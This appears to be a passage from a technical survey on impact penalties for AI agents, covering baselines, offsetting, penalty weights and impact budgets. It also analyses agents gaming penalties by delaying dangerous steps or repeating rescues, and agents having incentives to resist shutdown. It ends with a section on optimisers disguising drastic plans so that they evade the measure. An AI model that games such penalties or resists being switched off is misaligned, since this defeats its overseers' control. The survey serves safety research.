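When the agent accelerates, the rollout predicts a collision, so the agent incurs the penalty for the collision before it happens. By the time the car reaches the light, a collision will happen by default. Driving on adds no penalty, while braking changes the predicted future and may add another 10. So the penalty never favours braking, and any reward for arriving early favours driving on. A baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start would give the right incentive, because the pedestrian is unharmed in that case.

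Lindner and colleagues discuss a milder case, in which an agent leaves the front door open on its way to the shop and the wind knocks over a vase. With rollouts, the agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, even if it then closes the door. They argue that reversing an effect is desirable when the effect was only a means to complete the task, like the open door, and undesirable when it was the purpose of the task, like rescuing a vase. A path-based sum rewards neither kind of reversal, which prevents the agent from undoing its own useful work but also gives it no reason to shut the door.

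### Plans that are dangerous to interrupt

Each rollout assumes that the agent stops after its current step. A plan can therefore incur a large penalty for what would happen if the agent abandoned it halfway, even if the agent never does. Consider a surgical robot removing an appendix. In the rollout after the first incision, the patient is left with an open wound, which could be fatal. Closing the wound later does not reduce this penalty, and it adds a second large one if the measure counts all changes. If the penalty were strong enough to prevent serious harm elsewhere, the robot would never begin the operation.

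This caution makes the agent safer to switch off, which operators may need to do at any moment. If every step has a low penalty, the agent is unlikely to be in the middle of something that only it can finish safely. A displacement penalty on the completed plan doesn't provide this protection, because an agent juggling explosives has a low expected displacement as long as it expects to catch them all.

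The agent may also postpone the dangerous part instead of avoiding it. Turner saw this in a grid world called Beware of Dog, where the agent has to reach a goal without running over a dog. Crossing the dog's path is harmless if the agent keeps moving, but the rollout assumes that it stops there. The AUP agent waited to cross until near the end of its plan, when the rollouts were too short to produce a penalty. The delay didn't make the crossing any safer for the dog. A designer could prevent this by making every rollout equally long, but the agent might then never cross.

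### The size of a step

One remedy for both problems is to treat several actions as a single step. If "open the door, go out and close it" counts as one step, the comparison begins and ends with a closed door. Naiff and Goel consider comparing a plan of τ steps with τ steps of inaction. The agent then has an incentive to undo temporary changes within that window. Effects that appear after the window are still not penalized unless a rollout covers them.

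They think a short window may be a reasonable compromise. People want a robot to close the door on its way out, but reversing a change made long ago could do serious harm, because others may have made decisions that depend on it. A window of one step gives the path-based sum, and a window as long as the task gives the end displacement. But intermediate windows can produce arbitrary results. If one window ends after the robot opens the door and the next begins before the robot closes it, the robot again has no incentive to close the door.

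Dividing an action into smaller steps can raise its total measured impact but, by the triangle inequality, can never lower it. Suppose a robot carries a ladder through the only doorway of a room. Measured as a single action, this has an impact of 0, because people are as able to leave the room afterwards as they were before. If the designer divides it into two steps, the first blocks the doorway and the second clears it. Each is a change of 1, for a total of 2. Dividing a steady movement in one direction leaves the total the same, because ten steps of a tenth the size add up to the original distance.

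The size of the penalty depends partly on how often the agent chooses an action. Two robots may move in the same way but incur different penalties because one chooses an action every second and the other every tenth of a second. A value of β that suits one may be wrong for the other. Turner proposed measuring penalties in units of a small reference action, such as making one paperclip. This helps set the scale, but finer steps can still raise the total because the reference action remains a single step.

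Smaller steps also add more measurement error. Errors about intermediate states cancel in a displacement penalty, but not in a sum of absolute values. If a neural network's estimates make each action appear to change an attainable score by 0.01 when the action changes nothing, 1,000 actions produce a penalty of 10. The agent can avoid this penalty only by doing nothing, so a noisy path-based penalty discourages long tasks even when they are harmless.

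### A parallel in information theory

KL divergence behaves in a similar way over time. Let P be the distribution of complete histories x₁, …, x_N when the agent acts, and let Q be the distribution under its default behaviour. A standard result called the chain rule divides the divergence between them into one term for each step:

KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ E_P[KL(P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ‖ Q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))]

Each term compares what happens next with what would happen by default, given the same history. This resembles the stepwise baseline, which also branches off from the actual past. No term can be negative, so later steps can't reduce the total. The total is at least as large as the divergence between the distributions of the final state, because looking only at the final state discards information.

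Suppose a hall light has a 10% chance of being on in each of two hours, independently. An agent raises the chance to 90% in the first hour and does not change it in the second. The divergence between the final states is zero. The divergence between the whole histories is 0.9 · ln 9 + 0.1 · ln(1/9), or about 1.76, and all of it comes from the first hour.

The parallel has a limit. If the histories include the agent's actions, the probabilities of how the world responds to each action are the same in P and Q, so they cancel, and the remaining sum measures only how unusual the actions were. Pressing a doorbell would then have the same measured impact as pressing a detonator if both were equally unlikely under the default behaviour. AUP can distinguish them, because only the detonator destroys the agent's ability to pursue other goals.

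### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses "path" in a different sense, to mean a chain of arrows in a causal diagram, such as one from an agent's action, through a person's position, to the agent's reward. The method trains the agent only on effects that reach its reward without passing through a part of the world that the designer has marked as delicate. In the paper's example, an agent can take a long route to an ice cream for a reward of 1 or a short route for 10, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. The new method calculates the reward as if the person were still blocking the short route, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent may still use the short route. The method removes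 the incentive to use the person's position as a means to an end, but it doesn't measure or penalise changes to that position. In a simulated recommendation system, it slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever the system showed them.

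## Choosing between displacement and path: three tasks scored each way

Displacement and path-based measures differ most when an agent undoes something it did earlier. Three small tasks with invented figures show this. Each task lasts ten steps. An open door counts as 1 unit of impact and a broken vase as 5, and β is 1, so each unit of impact takes one point off the task reward.

In the door task, a robot goes out to a shop. It opens the front door at step 2 and either leaves it open or closes it at step 4. In the vase task, a vase on a conveyor belt will fall and break at step 3 unless the robot takes it off the belt, which earns 10 points. The robot removes it at step 2 and either keeps it safe or puts it back at step 4, in which case it breaks at step 6. In the machine task, an agent builds something of size 100, such as a computing cluster that uses most of a town's electricity. The cluster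 runs from step 3, and at step 6 the agent dismantles it without leaving a trace.

Both displacement measures here use the inaction baseline. The path-based sum uses the stepwise baseline with inaction rollouts and counts changes in both directions.

| Behaviour | End displacement | Running displacement | Path-based sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Door left open | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Door closed at step 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
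| Vase rescued and kept | 5 | 40 | 5 |
| Vase rescued, then put back | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| Machine built, then dismantled | 0 | 300 | 200 |

The rescued vase has a running displacement of 40 because it is whole for eight steps in which the baseline vase is broken. Putting the vase back reduces those eight steps to three.

Both displacement measures give the robot a reason to close the door. The path-based sum gives it a reason to leave the door open, because closing it is a second change. In the vase task, the robot's choice also depends on the 10 points for the rescue. Subtracting each penalty from the reward gives these scores:

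| Behaviour | End displacement | Running displacement | Path-based sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rescued and kept | 5 | −30 | 5 |
| Rescued, then put back | 10 | −5 | 0 |
| Not rescued | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot scores best under end displacement if it rescues the vase and puts it back, and under running displacement if it leaves the vase to fall. Only the path-based sum gives the best score to keeping the vase safe.

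Changing β would not fix the displacement measures. The robot earns 10 points whether or not it puts the vase back, and keeping the vase off the belt always means more displacement, so at any β above zero the robot prefers to put it back. With running displacement, a β below 2/3 makes the rescue worthwhile, but the robot still returns the vase to the belt afterwards.

In the machine task, suppose the agent earns 50 points for a job that requires the cluster. End displacement gives no penalty, so the agent builds the cluster. Under the other two measures, the penalty is much larger than the 50 points earned.

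### Peak displacement

A designer who wants end displacement's tolerance for temporary changes, but not the cluster, can also limit the largest distance the world reaches at any step:

peak displacement = max(d₁, d₂, …, d_N)

The peak is 1 in the door task, 5 in the vase task and 100 in the machine task. A limit of 20 would allow the robot to open doors and rescue vases but rule out the cluster, however much it earned. The limit doesn't affect whether the robot closes the door or puts back the vase, because the peak is the same either way. It therefore works best alongside a penalty on end displacement, which gives the robot a reason to reverse its changes.

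The path-based sum also blocks the cluster, but it treats many small changes like one enormous one. A robot that opens and closes a door a hundred times has a path-based sum of 200, the same as the machine, while its peak displacement is 1. In a static world, with a distance that is the same in both directions, the triangle inequality gives

path-based sum ≥ 2 × peak displacement − end displacement

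A limit on the path therefore also limits the peak, but a robot that opens and closes doors and drawers all day would soon use it up. A limit on the peak, by contrast, would allow any number of separate excursions of size 19, and a hundred of those could disrupt a town more than the cluster did.

### Why no sum can tell good undoing from bad

A weighted sum of the two measures can't make the robot both close the door and keep the vase. Suppose the penalty is a times the end displacement plus b times the path-based sum. Leaving the door open then incurs a penalty of a + b and closing it 2b, so the robot closes the door only if a is greater than b. Keeping the vase incurs 5a + 5b and putting it back 10b, so the robot keeps the vase only if a is less than b.

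Other formulas have the same problem. Suppose the robot's task is now to air a stuffy room, and it earns its reward at the moment it opens the door. Closing the door two steps later would defeat the purpose of this task, but is desirable when the robot is on its way to the shop. The door moves in the same way at the same times in both tasks, so the distances and the size of each change are identical. Any formula that uses only those numbers has to favour closing the door in both tasks or in neither. A designer has to specify what the open door was for through the task reward, the baseline or the deviation measure.

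### Wanted and unwanted offsetting

Lindner and colleagues want an agent to undo effects that were only a means to finishing the task, such as the open door, but to keep the effects the task was meant to achieve, such as the unbroken vase. They trace unwanted offsetting to how designers write rewards. A designer usually rewards a sign of completion, such as the vase leaving the belt, but not the consequences that made the task worth doing. The penalty still applies to those consequences, and no reward outweighs it.

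They suggest using a causal diagram to tell the two apart. The designer would mark the goal state, find everything it causes, and stop the agent from interfering with those effects while letting it offset all others. Reaching the shop doesn't cause the front door to be open, so the robot could close it. The rescue does cause the vase to be whole, so the robot would have to leave it intact.

Daniel Filan's *test cases for impact regularisation methods* includes two scenarios that are difficult for this rule. In one, a system paints a car pink, and the car's owner would notice and post about it online. The system could reduce its impact by tricking the owner into not noticing. In the other, a system has built most of a nuclear power plant. The plant will soon start running, and it will release dangerous radiation unless the system adds the safety features.

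The owner's surprise and the radiation both follow from completing the task, but the system should prevent only the radiation. A rule that protects all consequences of the goal would protect both. The designer could define the goal as a *safe* power plant, but that requires foreseeing the radiation, and an impact penalty is meant to help with unforeseen harms. Discussing the plant with Filan on AXRP in 2021, Krakovna said that separating intended consequences from the others might require information about human preferences. That seems right, because a causal diagram records causes and effects but not whether anyone wanted them.

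### Krakovna's trade-off between baselines

In a 2020 analysis of baselines, Krakovna describes a conflict between two aims. A penalty should give the agent a reason to stop delayed effects it has already started, but no reason to undo its task. The inaction baseline achieves only the first aim and the stepwise baseline only the second, as the red light and conveyor belt examples showed.

The starting state baseline avoids the conflict in the vase task, but it encourages interference, as in the sushi experiment. It also works only when the task is to preserve something. For example, a robot that has painted a car pink and collected its reward could lower its penalty by restoring the original colour.

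Krakovna chose the inaction baseline and relied on the task reward to protect the finished work. On AXRP she described this as a division of labour, in which the reward specifies what to do and the penalty what not to do. A technical drawback is that the inaction baseline depends on how many steps have passed, while in standard reinforcement learning the reward depends only on the current state and action. One of her remedies is to calculate a single penalty at the start by comparing the predicted outcome of the agent's policy with that of inaction. This penalizes expected end displacement, but it requires a model of everything the agent might do, whereas an inaction rollout only requires a model of what happens when the agent does nothing.

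### Rewarding the finished state

The most direct way to protect the finished work is to reward the result instead of the act. In the vase task, the designer could give the 10 points at step 10 if the vase is safe, and nothing for taking it off the belt. With end displacement, the robot then scores 5 for keeping the vase and 0 for putting it back. The robot still has a reason to close the front door in the door task, so end displacement gives the right behaviour in both tasks. Running displacement needs a much larger reward, because the penalty for keeping the vase is 40.

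This change also removes the incentive to repeat the rescue, which neither measure reliably does. On AXRP, Filan pointed out that rewarding each rescue encourages the agent to keep putting the vase back and rescuing it again. Krakovna replied that agents had done this in the first version of her environment. She stopped it by placing a returned vase ahead of the agent on the belt, where the agent could never catch up with it. In the example here, each extra round earns 10 points and adds 10 to the path-based sum. At β = 1 the robot gains nothing from repeating the rescue, but at any lower β it would keep going.

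Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to rewarding the finished state. One is that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent accept other side effects. Suppose the good consequences of a cancer cure measure about 1,000 units. The designer doesn't know the exact figure and sets the reward at 2,000 to be safe. If the agent can't produce the cure without causing another 900 units of damage, it will produce the cure anyway.

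They also point out that many tasks have no finished state. An assistant that answers email all day earns its reward a little at a time and never finishes the work.

Their remaining objection is that an agent which keeps earning rewards after completing its task has a reason to resist being switched off, and may also have a reason to stop its owner from changing the result. For example, a robot that earns a point for every minute a room stays tidy could earn more by keeping people out. A single reward at a fixed time weakens the objection about switching off, because the vase can still be safe at step 10 with the robot turned off. But the robot would still gain from stopping anyone from moving the vase before then.

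These objections matter most for tasks with wide or open-ended consequences. Filan's examples were a cancer cure and the invention of the internet, which would lead people to do more useful things than any reward function could list. Krakovna agreed that this was hard and was unsure whether it was feasible. For a vase or a bookshelf, though, the finished state is easy to describe and the reward can be modest, so the method should work well.

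### Resetting the baseline

If the designer can't reward the finished state, they can restart the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent earns a task reward. Before each reset, the penalty has to cover the effects of what the agent has done so far, including delayed effects that an inaction rollout predicts. Otherwise the reset would leave those effects unpenalized.

In the vase task, the robot earns its reward at step 2. The rollout predicts a whole vase instead of a broken one, so the penalty is 5. The baseline then resets to one with a whole vase, so keeping the vase adds nothing and putting it back adds another 5. The totals are 5 and 10, as with the path-based sum. In the door task, the robot earns its reward when it reaches the shop, so the penalty is 1 if the door is open by then and 0 if it is closed, as with end displacement. The reset gives the right incentive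 in both tasks.

Resetting the baseline at each reward works in these tasks because the rewards come at convenient moments. A robot building a shelf may earn its reward when the last screw is in, while sawdust still covers the floor. The penalty for the sawdust applies at that moment, and the dusty floor becomes part of the new baseline. Sweeping up afterwards, as most people would, would not reduce the penalty. If the agent earns something at every step, the baseline also resets at every step and becomes the stepwise baseline, which gives the agent no reason to close the door. The method therefore suits tasks with rare rewards and no reward shaping. Krakovna told the AXRP podcast that the idea felt "a bit hacky" and that she had no good answer to the problem as a whole.

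Lindner and colleagues suggest a different change for penalties that use rollouts: letting the rollout follow the agent's own policy instead of assuming that the agent stops. A robot that plans to close the door would then face no penalty for an open door when it sets out. But the change works only if something holds the agent to its original plan, because a robot that makes a new plan at every step could open the door intending to close it, then find at step 4 that closing it brings no benefit.

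### Penalising only irreversible change

A penalty can also ignore every change that the agent could reverse. Undiscounted relative reachability does this if it counts only losses of reachability. Krakovna and colleagues found that this version, with the inaction baseline, passed the sushi, vase and box tests.

In the vase task, the robot would score 10 whether it kept the vase or put it back. The penalty removes the robot's reason to break the vase but gives it no reason to protect it. An open door also carries no penalty by itself, but the robot has a reason to close it if it predicts that the wind will knock over a vase in the hall. The cluster carries no penalty as long as the agent can dismantle it. This measure is a poor choice for a system that can do anything on the scale of the cluster, both for that reason and because, as described earlier, it led an agent to disable its off switch.

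The designer also has to decide what counts as reversing a change. Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, imagines a robot whose fastest route crosses a shallow pool and knocks a bucket of water into it. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. If people care only about having a bucketful of water, the robot can reverse the change by refilling the bucket. If a factory needs that exact balance of salts, restoring it takes a lot of work. If the water is from the last bath a woman's husband took before he died, nobody can restore it. The robot can't avoid all irreversible changes, because almost every action permanently alters some detail that somebody could care about.

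In the discussion of the post, one commenter argued that attainable utility could handle much of this without knowing anyone's preferences. If a salt mixture is hard to recreate, losing it makes many goals harder to achieve, which raises the penalty for spilling it. This argument works for the factory but not for the bath water, which is useful for almost nothing. Krakovna proposed lowering β when the task is urgent, such as putting out a fire on the far side of the pool, and giving extra weight to the states or goals that people value. An agent might infer those weights from how people have arranged the world. She and Armstrong agreed that this would require much less than a full account of human preferences.

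### A decision procedure

The designer should first consider the largest change the agent could cause. If it could build something like the cluster, or get people to build it, a limit on peak displacement from the inaction baseline is worthwhile whatever else the penalty contains. A path-based sum doesn't replace this limit, because the stepwise baseline leaves out people's later reactions unless a rollout predicts them. The choice of main penalty then depends mostly on the reward and on what would happen if the agent undid its effects.

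| Condition | Measure to use | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone can check the finished state and the reward can depend on it | End displacement | The agent has a reason to clean up, and the reward protects the result |
| The reward is for separate acts or builds up over time, and undoing the work would do harm | Path-based sum with rollouts | Undoing the work adds to the penalty |
| Operators may stop the agent at any moment | Path-based sum with rollouts | The penalty covers what would follow if the agent stopped halfway |
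| A temporary disruption does more harm the longer it lasts | Running displacement, leaving out whatever the task is meant to change | The agent has a reason to end the disruption quickly |
| Rewards are rare, and the agent can clean up before each one | End displacement with a reset at each reward | The agent cleans up first and then has no reason to undo its work |
| Only permanent damage matters, and the agent can't resist being switched off | End displacement, counting only irreversible losses | The agent can make temporary changes freely |

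When two conditions conflict, the designer should compare the likely mistakes. Under a path-based sum, the agent leaves doors open and sawdust on the floor, but a separate reward for tidying up can often correct this. Under end displacement, a badly placed reward can lead the agent to destroy the result of the task. If the designer can't tell whether the reward protects the result, the path-based sum is the safer choice for tasks such as rescues, repairs and medical treatment. It is a poor choice for driving and other tasks in which the agent starts something dangerous and has to stop it later.

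The baseline should also start no earlier than the penalty. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent may have acted before it took impact into account, in which case the inaction baseline would push it to reverse those actions regardless of the harm this would cause. If a company adds an impact penalty to a scheduling system that has run for a year, a baseline from the system's first day would give it a reason to cancel the appointments it made during that year.

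End displacement suits a software agent that moves a company's records to a new database, because someone can check that every record has arrived and the temporary copies are gone. The agent also needs a peak limit low enough to stop it from taking the whole company offline during the move. An email assistant has no such finished state, and people can't unread its messages. A path-based sum suits it better, because sending a correction doesn't cancel the penalty for the original message. The designer can add a small reward for corrections, so that the assistant still has a reason to send one after a mistake.

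## Setting how much impact to allow

Once designers can measure and add up an agent's impact, they have to decide how much to allow. In the usual formula, this means choosing β, the weight on the penalty. If β is too low, the agent behaves as if there were no penalty, and if it is too high, the agent does nothing.

Lindner and colleagues point out that β also converts units of impact into units of reward. If a designer starts counting a trading agent's profits in pence instead of pounds, the reward becomes 100 times larger, and β must grow 100-fold to have the same effect. They also cite Turner and colleagues' rule of thumb that the weight reflects how far the designer thinks the reward may be misspecified.

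Experiments haven't produced a value that suits every purpose. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) trained agents to create and remove patterns in a simulated world. The penalty almost always reduced performance, and no single weight was clearly the best compromise between performance and safety.

### Lowering the weight until the agent is useful

Armstrong and Levinstein think it is unsafe to set β by starting with a value so high that the agent does nothing and lowering it until the agent completes its task. The designer might lower the weight a million times with no effect, and the next reduction might take the agent straight from inaction to dangerous behaviour.

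Whether this happens depends on the plans available to the agent. Suppose it has three plans, each with a task score between 0 and 1. The table gives each plan's impact according to two measures.

| Plan | Task score | Impact, measure A | Impact, measure B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasonable plan | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Catastrophe | 1 | 10 | 1.2 |

With measure A, the agent does nothing while β is above 0.7, chooses the reasonable plan when β is between 0.7 and about 0.03, and chooses the catastrophe below that. With measure B, it does nothing while β is above about 0.83 and chooses the catastrophe below that, so it never chooses the reasonable plan.

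In this example, a safe and useful range exists only if the reasonable plan earns more score per unit of impact than the catastrophe. With measure A, the reasonable plan earns 0.7 per unit and the catastrophe earns 0.1. With measure B, the catastrophe earns about 0.83.

*How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2020) compares the agent's choice to choosing between two odd jobs. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, and a newspaper route pays $45 for four. The route averages $11.25 an hour, but somebody who values an hour at $10 should still choose the lawn, because the three extra hours bring in only $25, or about $8.33 each. In the same way, the agent will choose a catastrophic plan only if its extra reward outweighs its extra impact, compared with the reasonable plan as well as with doing nothing.

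The post also gives a condition that guarantees a safe range without a list of every possible plan:

C / r ≥ k / (u₁ − u₀)

C is the smallest impact of any catastrophe, and r is the largest impact of any reasonable plan the designer needs to consider. The best and worst scores among the reasonable plans are u₁ and u₀, and all scores lie between 0 and 1. Once β is below (u₁ − u₀)/r, the best reasonable plan beats every plan that scores less than u₀. A catastrophe can gain at most 1 point, so it can't beat doing nothing until β is below 1/C. If the condition holds, (u₁ − u₀)/r is at least k times 1/C.

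For example, if every catastrophe has at least 10 times the impact of the reasonable plans, and the reasonable scores differ by 0.3, then k is 3, and the designer can halve β repeatedly without skipping the safe range. Subtracting a fixed amount is riskier, as Lindner and colleagues warn. With measure A, a designer who starts with β at 10 and subtracts 1 each time eventually goes from 1, where the agent does nothing, to 0, where it chooses the catastrophe. Halving from 10 gives 5, 2.5, 1.25 and then 0.625, where the agent chooses the reasonable plan.

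TurnTrout acknowledges that designers would still have to estimate the ratio C/r informally. Armstrong and Levinstein worry mainly that this ratio may be too small for any powerful AI. If people learn that the AI did anything at all, the news could affect economic policy, philosophy and the future of AI research. An AI that can predict these effects would assign a large impact even to a harmless action, so it would either do nothing or accept a large impact.

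Naiff and Goel add that the safe range may be unstable, and that people may not notice when the agent leaves it. The agent may know about a long-term effect that its designers haven't foreseen, so a good result today doesn't show that β is still high enough.

### A budget measured in paperclips

Even with a wide safe range, the designer needs a safe starting point. Turner's first version of AUP measures the allowance with the reference action mentioned earlier, making one paperclip. The designer builds a machine that does this with a tiny amount of energy when the agent sends a signal. The agent estimates the impact of sending the signal, and this estimate is the *impact unit*, U. The designer then chooses a budget of N units, and the agent maximises

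u − (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / (N · U)

where u is the task score, between 0 and 1, and each c is the AUP penalty for one action. This is the usual formula with β = 1/(N · U).

Suppose making a paperclip has an impact of 0.001 and N is 50, so the budget is 0.05. An action with an impact of 0.02 takes 0.4 off the score. An action with an impact of 0.06 exceeds the budget and takes off 1.2. The task score is at most 1, so any plan that includes this second action scores at most −0.2. Later actions can't reduce the penalty, because AUP penalties only add up. Doing nothing has no penalty and scores at least 0, so the agent never chooses the second action.

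The agent doesn't necessarily use the whole budget. A task that would raise the score by only 0.3 justifies using at most 15 of the 50 units.

The agent estimates the unit again at every step. Turner expected that an agent with a solar system's worth of computers would therefore have about the same impact budget as before, although it might make several times as many paperclips with it. One paperclip might have an unusually large impact for some reason, so he suggested taking the smallest non-zero impact among 50 similar actions, and then the smallest such value the agent has ever calculated. If the unit comes out at zero, every action except doing nothing gets a penalty of 1.01, which stops the agent. (A separate rule is meant to discourage the agent from inflating the unit.)

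The budget covers a fixed period, after which past penalties no longer count. Turner's example was 100 years. If the period were one day, the agent would in effect get a new budget every day.

### Raising the budget

Turner recommends starting with a small impact budget N, raising it slowly and stopping as soon as the agent is useful, because nobody knows which plans a larger budget allows until they try it. Starting small may also reveal a badly chosen goal early. An agent with a large budget could pretend to be harmless, but Turner expects one with a small budget to pursue its goal as far as the budget allows.

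If the allowance rises one unit at a time, the first few increases are the largest in relative terms. Going from 1 to 2 doubles the allowance, while going from 100 to 101 raises it by 1%. This is a good reason to choose a very small unit.

The AI researcher Abram Demski objected that people would get greedy and keep raising the budget. Turner agreed, but knew of no reliable way to find the lowest workable budget automatically without information about human values. (Some methods from 2026 do calibrate the weight automatically.)

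A numerical example shows why the temptation is dangerous. Suppose a reasonable plan scores 0.7 and has an impact of 40 units, while a catastrophe scores 1 and has an impact of 400. The agent starts choosing the reasonable plan when N passes 57 and switches to the catastrophe when N passes 1,200. If its owners start at 58 and raise the budget by 10% every quarter, the agent switches at the 32nd increase, after eight years. In this simple case, its behaviour doesn't change before then, so a long record of safe operation is no evidence that the next increase will be safe. With more plans available, some increases would improve performance, which would make the next one harder to refuse.

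Turner raised a related concern about competition between developers in *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, an online discussion he started. Starting with a low budget and raising it slowly takes time, so competitors have a reason to skip this. If many groups can build powerful AI but can't align it with human values, the first to set its budget too high, or to discard the measure, could cause a disaster for everyone. A rule about when to stop raising the budget is probably more reliable if the team writes it before seeing any results, and if someone who doesn't profit from the agent's performance has to approve exceptions.

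### A price, a total limit or a limit on each step

A penalty reduces the agent's reward for causing impact, so the agent can still accept any amount of impact if the reward is large enough. A designer can instead set a hard limit on the total impact or on the impact of each step.

Suppose a software agent is deleting old files, and each deletion counts as 1 unit of impact. One designer limits the agent to 5 units per step, and another limits it to 50 units in total.

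| Plan | At most 5 per step | At most 50 in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One deletion of 60 files | blocked | blocked |
| 10 deletions of 4 files each | allowed | allowed |
| 1,000 deletions of 4 files each | allowed, 4,000 files gone | stopped after 12 deletions, 48 files gone |

The per-step limit doesn't protect even the 60 files in the first row, because the agent can delete them in 15 groups of 4. It does prevent sudden large changes, which gives people time to notice that something is wrong. A total limit stops gradual damage, as long as the agent can't recover its allowance by undoing earlier changes.

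A penalty weight can allow as much damage as the per-step limit. Suppose β is 0.01 and each deletion of 4 files earns 0.1 points. The penalty for each deletion is 0.04 points, so the agent gains from making all 1,000. But if the total task reward can't exceed 1 point, as in Turner's budget, no plan that deletes more than 100 files can beat doing nothing.

In the comments on TurnTrout's post, Donald Hobson argued for a hard limit on impact by imagining a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A penalty on impact would allow this plan, which would probably involve taking over the universe. TurnTrout replied that the post assumes utility between 0 and 1, so no plan could have such a high utility. This answers the example, but the safety case then depends on the cap on utility.

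A hard limit also works in some cases where no penalty weight does. With measure B in the earlier example, a limit of 1.1 allows the reasonable plan and blocks the catastrophe. TurnTrout proves that, in general, if the agent would choose a plan under some penalty weight, it would also choose that plan under some limit, and that the reverse isn't true.

A hard limit has the disadvantage of giving the agent no reason to reduce its impact further once it is within the limit. With a limit of 9 under measure A, the agent would prefer a plan with a score of 0.701 and an impact of 9 to the reasonable plan, which scores 0.7 with an impact of 1. TurnTrout prefers a penalty weighted by β, partly because it usually lets the designer loosen the setting further before a catastrophe becomes the best choice. With measure A, once the reasonable plan has become the best choice, the designer can lower β by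 a factor of 21 before the catastrophe replaces it, whereas a hard limit can rise only tenfold. This advantage depends on the reasonable plan's score. If it were 0.5 instead of 0.7, the factor for β would be 9, slightly less than for the hard limit.

Lindner and colleagues describe how the penalty weight β relates to a limit on impact. In optimisation theory, β is the limit's Lagrange multiplier, the weight at which the best plan with a penalty is also the best plan within the limit. A designer can therefore state a limit, which is often more natural, and look for the corresponding β. Such a β may not exist when there are only a few separate plans, as the example of Measure B shows.

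For an agent that could do serious damage, a limit on total impact combined with a penalty for impact seems best. The limit still holds if the designer has set the rewards too high, and the penalty discourages unnecessary impact below the limit. A limit on impact per step is a useful addition where people are watching the agent.

Separate limits can also fail when there are many agents. Armstrong and Levinstein note that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. A hundred copies of the file-clearing agent, each with a total limit of 50, could delete 5,000 files. If one owner runs all the copies, the simplest solution is to make them share one budget.

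### Whether a value-neutral measure can be safe and useful

If useful work has as much measured impact as a catastrophe, no impact budget can allow the work and still prevent the catastrophe. Rohin Shah argued in March 2019 that it is hard for an impact measure to be objective (independent of human values), safe (able to prevent every catastrophe) and useful at the same time. He expected measures with the first two properties to lose much of their usefulness.

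It is easy to make an impact penalty objective and safe, but hard to make one that also allows large changes people want. If the task reward can't exceed 1, a penalty of 1.01 on every action except doing nothing is objective and keeps the agent safe, but the agent never acts. A limit strict enough to prevent an epidemic might also prevent a vaccination campaign, because both change millions of lives.

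In an exchange with Turner, Shah gave the example of designing a robot to care for elderly people. He suspected that AUP would either prevent an AI from designing the robot or allow a plan that led to a catastrophe, for instance because the design helped people build a dangerous AI. Turner replied that researchers should be very careful about claiming that no possible measure could work, since it is easy to mistake "I don't see how to do it" for "it can't be done". Shah accepted that his wording had been too strong, but still wanted any new proposal to explain why his argument didn't apply to it.

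Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, raised a different problem in the discussion Turner started. AUP aims only to prevent catastrophes, so an agent that relied on it for safety could still cause lesser harms. People couldn't safely use such an agent for ordinary goals such as inventing a better widget. They would have to reserve it for reducing the risk of human extinction, where some lesser harm might be worth accepting.

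Hubinger doubted that a penalty would add much once designers could teach a system human values, and another contributor to *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* had a similar doubt. To ignore chaotic side effects such as changes in the weather, a measure would need to represent the world much as people do when they judge what matters, and teaching a system to do that might take as much human input as teaching it human values.

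Krakovna replied that a measure needn't be value-neutral, as long as designing it is easier than teaching a system everything people value. She pointed to RLSP, a method that infers what people care about from the state of the world when the agent starts, without asking anyone. She also thought a designer might choose a broad sample of goals that people care about and rely on generalisation to cover the rest.

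Naiff and Goel give several reasons to think that impact is easier to learn than values. The measure has to be accurate mainly for low-impact actions, because it only needs to recognise that the others are too large. Overestimating impact makes the agent less useful but not more dangerous. People also agree about impact more than they agree about value, since supporters and opponents of an invasion would both call it a major event. Where two people do disagree, the designer can use the higher of their estimates:

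d(A, B) = max(d_A, d_B)

Taking the highest estimate works better for a household robot than for a system that serves a whole country. Among millions of people, somebody would object strongly to almost any action, so this rule could make almost every action unacceptable. Because Krakovna's reply gives up objectivity, it doesn't answer Shah's argument against strictly value-neutral measures, but designers don't need such a measure for most practical purposes.

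Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making exceptions for specific large effects, because designers usually know which one they want even if they can't list all the harmful ones. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth, and two AIs each calculate one coordinate for aiming a laser at it. Each is designed to consider only outcomes in which the other was never switched on. In those outcomes the laser misses, so providing a correct coordinate has little impact. In reality both AIs are on, so the laser hits the asteroid and deflects it. The method fails if either AI can observe that the other is on, because that contradicts its assumption.

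Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether low impact would help with the dangers he considers most likely. He expects AI to make the world change faster and become harder to understand, until people gradually lose control. People would want AI to help them negotiate agreements and improve institutions, and he doubts that these intended effects have less objective impact than the disasters. He thinks low impact is mainly useful if everybody has agreed not to transform the world with AI and wants to avoid doing so by accident, a situation he considers unlikely. *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* responds to criticisms of this kind by saying that impact penalties were never meant to be a complete solution.

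## How an optimiser can evade the penalty

An agent can lower its impact penalty by changing the world less or by finding changes whose impact the measure underestimates. A weak agent rarely finds such changes, but a strong optimiser compares far more plans, and the best-scoring ones are likely to include those whose impact the measure underestimates most.

Suppose an agent has three plans.

| Plan | Task score | Real impact | Measured impact |
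| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modest | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Drastic | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Drastic, disguised | 1 | 5 | 0.05 |

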